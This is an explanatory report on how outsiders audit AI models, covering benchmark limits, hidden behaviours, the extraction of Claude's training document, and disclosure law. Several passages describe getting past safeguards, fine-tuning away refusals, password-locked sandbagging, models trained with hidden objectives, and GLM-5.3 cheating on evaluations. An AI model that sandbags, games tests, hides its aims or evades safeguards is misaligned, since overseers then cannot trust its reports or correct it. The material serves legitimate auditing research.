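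Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested the controls and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Two groups with less at stake in the comparison also tested GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

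### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A test measures what the tester got the model to do. Someone with a better prompt, better tools or more patience may get it to do more.

Benchmark scores also depend on the wording of the instructions and the model's settings. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, on how to lay out the answer. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for the later version, lists three levels of reasoning effort and asks anyone reproducing its benchmark results to keep the highest. The two government reports give slightly different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% and 24%, though the model and the 41 flaws were the same.

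Repeated attempts can turn a failure into a success. If Kimi K3 really completes the simulated attack one time in ten, a tester who tries once will usually conclude that it can't. An attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, because

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With only one success in ten, the true rate is itself very uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

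Further training has the largest effect, and open-weight models are the only ones that anyone can train further. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to stop refusing harmful requests, and its refusal rate on two tests fell to about 1%. CAISI left GLM-5.2's own refusals intact and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, because an attacker who downloads the weights can remove the refusals first.

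Training can also reveal skills that a model doesn't normally show. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. An outsider who reports that a model can't do something should therefore say how hard they tried, including the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and any fine-tuning.

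### Scores that are too high

Tests also often overestimate what a model can do. If a model was trained on the test questions, it can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions on a 100-question test, but has memorised 20 of the answers from its training data. It will get those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a score of 60 instead of 50.

Outsiders can check whether a model has memorised a test by writing new questions that match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Models that assigned higher probability to the old questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised those questions.

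CAISI used PortBench, a private test, to question one of Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for programming. On PortBench, which CAISI called uncontaminated, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had reached a similar result with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

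This looks like evidence that the public scores were inflated, but CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 don't settle it. GPT-5.5 led by only 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The two tests differ in difficulty, so odds give a fairer comparison. (A score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1.)

| Comparison model | Its odds divided by GLM-5.2's, public test | Same, private test |
|---|---|---|
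| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

GLM-5.2 does far worse than GPT-5.5 on the private test, but it is equally far behind Opus 4.8 on both tests. PortBench also tests a different skill, and GPT-5.5 may simply be good at it. A new set of SWE-bench-style questions would be a better check.

Models can also cheat on a test, for instance by finding the answer file. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking instructions in some of its evaluations. An automatic grader would count such answers as correct, so testers need to read the transcripts to know whether a high score reflects the skill they meant to measure.

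### The released weights and the running service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It chose a quantised version because Z.ai appears to use the same one for its customers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, and warns that results there may differ, especially for safety.

The difference arises because a company that offers a model as a service can put a filter in front of it to block dangerous requests, and can add or remove that filter without changing the weights. CAISI switched these filters off for the American models when measuring ability and left them on when measuring safety. This is reasonable, but it means the public cannot use the American models in the form that got the high hacking scores. GLM-5.2 had no filter in either test, since somebody who downloads it wouldn't have one.

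The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights, so they must have tested a hosted version. Their results are good evidence about the downloadable model only if Moonshot released the weights they tested. The results may also not apply to a model bought through a reseller, since some resellers appear to substitute a different one.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

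Outsiders also learn little from ability tests about what a developer was trying to achieve. According to its summary, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, heavily censored politically sensitive subjects in Chinese but censored them relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have concluded that the model was lightly censored.

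In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. The rate rose from about 19% under ordinary conditions to about 27%. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service could not have been the cause. CrowdStrike suggested that the behaviour might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and did not accuse DeepSeek of planting it.

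A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. CrowdStrike's result gives limited support to that warning. It also applies to any other model whose training is secret, because a tester has to think of including a topic such as Tibet before finding out that it affects the model's behavior.

### Comparing a model with its base

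If both the fine-tuned model and its base model are open-weight, an auditor can compare their activations to look for the subject of the fine-tuning, without having to guess which question would reveal it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that the subject often shows up in these differences even when the models are processing unrelated text.

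1. They gave both models the same random pieces of web text and recorded their internal activations.
2. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first few tokens, and averaged over many texts:

   difference = average of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

3. They translated this average into the tokens that it would make more likely.
4. They added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning had changed.

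The method works because it averages across texts. Their subjects vary, from football to tax for example, so the effects of those subjects mostly cancel out, and anything that fine-tuning adds to every text remains. When a model has been fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the exaggerated version writes about baking even when the prompt is unrelated.

The team tested this on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Some had been trained on false facts, some had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice, and some had been trained to keep a word secret. To measure success, the team had an AI agent investigate each model and say what the fine-tuning was about. An agent given the activation differences identified the broad subject more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the model, and specific details over 30 times better.

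These models are unusually easy cases, and Minder and colleagues warn against treating them as stand-ins for ordinary ones. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one narrow subject, and they suspect that the traces come from overtraining on it. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces largely disappeared. A commercial chatbot is trained on thousands of subjects at once, so its average difference may show little more than that it is a chatbot. The method is promising for a small model that somebody has fine-tuned for one purpose and uploaded without a model card.

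Other experiments have made the hidden aim harder to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system in its training would reward, including behavior rewarded by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, did not. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but outsiders hardly ever have that.

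*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of cases to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and doesn't admit to it when asked. How often an AI agent found the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it. Methods that gave useful clues on their own sometimes failed to help the agent. Outsiders don't know how a real developer trained its model, so they can't use these success rates to estimate how likely they are to find an aim in a commercial model.

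### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

Occasionally a model can recite its developer's aims. In late November 2025, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss asked it for its system prompt. The answer mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Language models often invent such things, so Weiss regenerated the text ten times. It came back the same apart from one missing parenthesis.

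A model that was inventing the document would be very unlikely to repeat it word for word. At most points in a piece of prose, several next words are plausible, so the model would produce different text on each attempt. The exact repetition therefore suggested that the model had memorised the document.

Weiss recovered the rest through Anthropic's API. He gave several copies of the model the text he already had, collected a short continuation from each, and kept the wording that enough of them agreed on. He then added that wording to the text and repeated the process, which produced a document of more than 10,000 words. It describes the character and priorities that Anthropic wanted Claude to have, with safety and support for human oversight ahead of helpfulness. Customers write their own system prompts when they use the API, so the text probably came from the model's weights rather than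 a hidden prompt.

Agreement was weaker evidence at this stage. Weiss had chosen settings that make the model almost always pick its most likely token, so even invented text would come out much the same each time. Copies of Claude also share its mistakes, so all of them could have produced the same wrong version of a sentence.

In early December Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic "did train Claude on it". She said the training included supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples its developer chose. She also said the versions people had extracted were not always completely accurate, but most were fairly faithful.

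That confirmed that the document existed and was used, but not its exact wording. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 was a later and longer text, so readers could not use it to check Weiss's version line by line. The earlier document also records how Anthropic wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to behave. Finding out whether the model does behave that way requires testing it.

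## Do outside findings hold developers to account?

Outside findings have led developers to correct model cards, withdraw datasets and credit the models they built on. They have rarely led to fines or damages by themselves. A mistaken finding can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. Upstage, for example, had to defend Solar Open in public while the government was deciding whether to keep the company in a national competition.

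### When a finding is ready to publish

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 pairs of models for undeclared relationships, and only 10 of the pairs really are related. The test detects 95% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Unrelated pairs | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |

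Only 9.5 of the 19.4 flagged pairs are related, so about half of the accusations would be false. The test rarely gets an unrelated pair wrong, but it has 99 times as many unrelated pairs to get wrong. If b is the base rate (the share of pairs that are related), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

share of accusations that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With a base rate of 50%, the same test would flag 475 related pairs and 5 unrelated ones, and 99% of the accusations would be true. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence when something else, such as an identifier left in a service's traffic, already pointed to that pair. A positive result from screening a whole repository is only a reason to look further.

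A second test would cut the list to about 9 true accusations and 0.1 false ones, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Repeating Ko's comparison on more of Solar Open's scaling factors would have repeated the mistake. Investigators should also run each comparison on models known to be unrelated, ideally of similar size and age.

An investigator who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter threshold. If twenty independent tests of one unrelated pair each have a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of any false accusation among 1,000 pairs at about 1%, the investigator needs a false-positive rate of 0.001% for each pair.

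Zhu and colleagues' tests can meet that standard because they calculate p-values. A benchmark can hardly meet it, because it would need about 300,000 unrelated pairs without an error to show with reasonable confidence that the error rate is so low. The lineage tool modelDNA got 107 pairs right, but its error rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean up to 27 false accusations in the example above.

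An investigator can also make fewer false accusations by not judging borderline cases. If that lowered the detection rate to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the investigator would make 8 true accusations and 1 false one.

Bin Adil and Aamir expected people to use modelDNA in disputes and built other precautions into it. The strongest wording in its reports is that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, and the reports include scores for unrelated pairs for comparison. The tool reports a contradiction only when the uploader has made a claim about the model's origin, so an empty field never counts as a false statement. The code and reference data are public, so anyone can rerun the tool to check a verdict.

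The developer should also have a chance to reply before publication, because it may hold evidence nobody else has. Upstage had training logs and checkpoints, and showing them to Ko privately might have prevented the accusation. But a warning can give a dishonest company time to change its service, so the team that audited API resellers did not contact the resellers. An investigator can save dated copies of the files or answers before asking for comment.

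Many of the people with the skill and motive to investigate a model compete with its developer, as Ko and Nex-AGI did. They should disclose that interest so that readers know to wait for an independent check. After the Solar Open dispute, the Korean industry wanted a standard procedure for such checks and standard model cards covering data sources, the training process and model design, according to VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

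### From a finding to a consequence

Developers correct their documentation fastest when the evidence is specific and easy to recheck. IplanRIO soon admitted that Rio 3.5 was a merge, and Cursor acknowledged using Kimi K2.5 after a user found the model's identifier. Findings that take enormous computing power to reproduce are easier to ignore, and none of the four Chinese companies appears to have answered the chip findings.

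Findings about datasets have had the most effect when an existing law with serious penalties applied. LAION withdrew LAION-5B immediately after Thiel's report, because possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime. Books3 went offline after a copyright complaint. By contrast, no law requires anyone to withdraw a dataset for over-representing romance novels.

In lawsuits, outside work mostly helps people decide whom to sue. The decisive evidence tends to come from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In the case that writers brought against Meta, the company's own paper had listed Books3. Internal messages that the court unsealed in January 2025 showed employees discussing downloads from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library.

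Leaks can reveal just as much. In 2024 the news site 404 Media published a leaked spreadsheet in which Runway staff listed YouTube channels as material for the company's video generator. By contrast, the *Washington Post* could show only that Sora's videos resembled particular films and games.

Official inquiries often start from something other than outsiders' findings. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves.

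### What journalists contributed to the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a federal judge approved on 20 July 2026, is the largest payment so far in a dispute over training data. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that the judge overruled all 53 objections. Several appeals have followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them by the time of the ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

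Journalists' searches of public datasets came early in the story:

1. In August 2023 Reisner identified the books in Books3 for *The Atlantic*.
2. In July 2024 the news organisation Proof News, which was investigating another part of the Pile, asked companies whether they had used it. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained Claude on the Pile, which contains Books3.
3. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic and cited that confirmation.
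4. During discovery, Anthropic's records showed that it had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from LibGen and a second pirate library, PiLiMi.
5. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated ones.
6. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone with eligible books from LibGen and PiLiMi. He left out Books3, partly because its files identified the books too poorly.

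The settled claims concern books from LibGen and PiLiMi, as AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* also records, so none of the money is for the dataset that journalists had searched. Most of the case's value rested on evidence from discovery. The journalists' work may have helped bring the case to court, but Anthropic had mentioned the Pile in a 2021 research paper, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could have found the connection there.

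No test of Claude's answers could have replaced the company's records, because the legal distinction depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books.

The settlement also does little to make developers document their models. Anthropic paid for downloading and keeping the books, not for leaving them out of its model cards. A settlement sets no legal precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out, so other developers can still argue that their conduct was lawful.

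### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act now makes some disclosure compulsory. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based, has to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The form is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for three kinds of information, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*:

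- the provider, the model and the broad types of data
- the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else
- the processing, including how the provider respects opt-outs from data mining and removes illegal content

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

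The form lets providers keep some details of their data secret. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider that got a private dataset from someone other than the rightsholders has to list it only if the dataset is already publicly known. For crawled data, large providers list the top 10% of website domains by volume, while small ones can list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the form for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures on size and composition.

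The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the data. An author who wants compensation still has to prove that in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

Compliance started slowly. By January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March, according to Tech Policy Press, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*. The researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin now keeps a public record of the summaries it has found. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by 2 December 2026 and had graded 64 of them, including these:

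| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The grades come from a 242-item questionnaire, but they are still one group's judgement. They measure how informative a summary is, and the group cannot tell whether the summary is true.

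The specific omissions are better evidence than the grades. In its August review, *Enforcement day is here!*, the AI Accountability Lab (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the version, so website owners could not look up which of their pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

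The group also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. Fourteen are Google's. Four belong to IBM's Granite family, even though IBM got by far the best score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may have disclosed much of the information, but not in the form the law requires, or not where the group looked.

The list is preliminary, and some cases depend on what counts as a new model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one is a modified version of the other, OpenAI may not need to publish a summary for both. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that providers might use the same distinction to pass off new models as updates of old ones and delay disclosure until 2027.

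The threat of fines probably did more than public criticism to raise the number of summaries from 5 to 80, since many appeared around the enforcement date. But outsiders can now pass on what they find. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

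### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers have to post a summary on 12 topics. These include who owns the datasets, how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic data.

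California legislators weakened AB 2013 after industry lobbying. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version required "a description" of the data and the final one requires "a high-level summary". The law does not define "high-level" and has no enforcement procedure of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The state will probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

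OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed, but judged that none was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Google published one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google says datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material, so an author can't tell from the statement whether their work was used.

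xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, then posted a limited summary the next day. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect, it says. California replies that the law asks only for general facts that help people compare products.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. He found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly and had not claimed that its datasets were unusual, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech grounds. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

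Others have sided with California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually opposes restrictions on speech, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate information about a product deserves a more relaxed constitutional test. A group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and overlap with benchmarks, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

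xAI's trade-secret argument is stronger for some facts than for others. A detailed recipe for filtering and mixing data could save a competitor months of work. It is much harder to see what a competitor would gain from learning that a dataset contained copyrighted books, when most large developers have used them.

### Checking what developers disclose

A disclosure can list data that the developer did not use or omit data that it did. Shen and colleagues point out that omissions are much harder to catch because outsiders don't know what to test for.

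| Statement | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "We used Common Crawl" | Look up a page in the archive, if the version is given | Whether the page survived filtering |
| "Our crawler respects opt-outs" | Check a website's server logs, if the crawler's name is given | Copies that came from third parties |
| "We used no copyrighted books" | Refute it with a long recited passage | Books that the model cannot recite |
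| "Collection ended in June" | Ask about unpredictable later events | The exact date |
| "We licensed this dataset" | Ask the supposed seller | The terms of the contract |

Vague statements are safest for a developer because nothing can refute them. For example, "We use publicly available data" would be true of nearly every language model. Regulators could therefore make outside checks much more effective by requiring developers to give names, versions and dates.

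Accountability also depends on how the law defines a text's presence in training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which a model completed a passage word for word although none of the passage's word sequences appeared in its training data. The model had learned the passage from altered versions. If the law counted only exact copies as present, a developer could train on slightly changed text and truthfully report that the original was absent.

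A search service would help authors more than a summary of the training data, because they could submit a text and learn whether the developer had trained on it. No current policy requires such a service, according to Shen and colleagues. Even with one, the public would have to trust the answers unless a regulator could inspect the data.

### How scrutiny changes incentives

A developer deciding whether to hide something can consider how likely discovery is and what the consequences would be. Outside investigators make discovery more likely, which should deter some concealment. For example, anyone planning an undeclared merge of open-weight models now has to expect others to compare the weights. There is little direct evidence of this effect because it is hard to count the times a developer decided not to conceal something.

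Disclosure can also be expensive. A developer that admits to using pirated books, as California's disclosure law requires, may face a copyright suit, and American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Omitting this risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations, so the total could be much higher, but Shen and colleagues think developers may rationally choose to break the disclosure law. Meta stopped listing its datasets soon after authors sued over the first list.

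Developers may also protect themselves by declaring too much. After US law required sesame to be labelled as an allergen, some food companies added it to products or listed it more widely, because over-reporting carried little risk. Saying that every dataset "may" contain copyrighted or personal data protects developers in the same way.

Critics of outside documentation worry that it lets developers avoid responsibility, because a developer has less reason to document its models if outsiders supply whatever is missing. Hugging Face staff wrote BERT's model card at no cost to Google, and academics in Dublin now search for documents that companies should have made easy to find.

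This risk is real for facts that anyone can copy from a paper, but small for the facts that matter most in disputes, because outsiders can't supply them. Shen and colleagues also argue that most consumers would never read a full account of training data. They want journalists, academics and non-profits to interpret it, so outsiders are needed even when developers comply.

The US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of sampled food products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Shen and colleagues use this example to argue that labels are only as reliable as their enforcement, and regulators have far fewer experts on AI than on food.

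Another objection is that outsiders examine open models most closely because they can. Researchers found an error in EleutherAI's description of a Pythia model because EleutherAI had published the training data in the order it was used. Apple disclosed that it had used RedPajama, a dataset that contained books, and this gave authors grounds to sue. A company that had used the same books without saying so would have been harder to accuse. Developers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

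The EU grades have the opposite effect, since the best ones went mostly to small developers of open models. Other comparisons can do the same by marking undisclosed information as a failure rather than leaving it out. Courts could go further and presume that a developer used a work if the developer broke its duty to disclose. That would remove much of the advantage of not disclosing, but it would also force some developers to pay for works they never used.

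Investigations can themselves expose private information. Hong's team found passports and job applications in CommonPool, and in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal real people's email addresses and phone numbers. Publishing the examples would have repeated the harm, and investigators can usually make the same point with counts and redacted samples. Carlini's team similarly protected a trade secret by withholding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

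### Legal risks for researchers

An investigator's legal risk depends largely on how they access the model. Someone who compares downloaded weights needs no account, so no provider can cut them off. Testing a chatbot usually means accepting terms that forbid reverse engineering or getting around safeguards. The provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it might also invoke the anti-hacking Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the ban on bypassing protections for copyrighted material.

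In the closest recent case, X Corp. sued two non-profits over the collection of posts to study hate speech on its social network. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. At the appeal hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Even if the non-profits win, they will have spent years defending themselves.

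Anyone who publishes an accusation risks a defamation claim. Truth is a defence in the United States, but in South Korea even a true statement can be criminal defamation unless it serves the public interest. Careful wording is therefore especially important in disputes such as the one over Solar Open.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for research on AI models. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Several large developers already protected research on security flaws, but those protections did not clearly cover work on bias or copied training data. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support of the proposal.

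Later that year, the US Copyright Office rejected researchers' request for an exemption from the ban on bypassing protections. It concluded that their problems came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

Developers object that they often can't tell a researcher from an attacker. An audit of memorised books may involve thousands of automated requests and attempts to get round refusals, much like the distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes. A promise of good faith isn't enough to distinguish them, because attackers would make it too.

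Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, so that developers would not choose their own critics. This would help academics more than the hobbyists and bloggers who have made some of the discoveries about undocumented models. The proposal also includes an independent appeal against account closures, which hobbyists and bloggers could use too.
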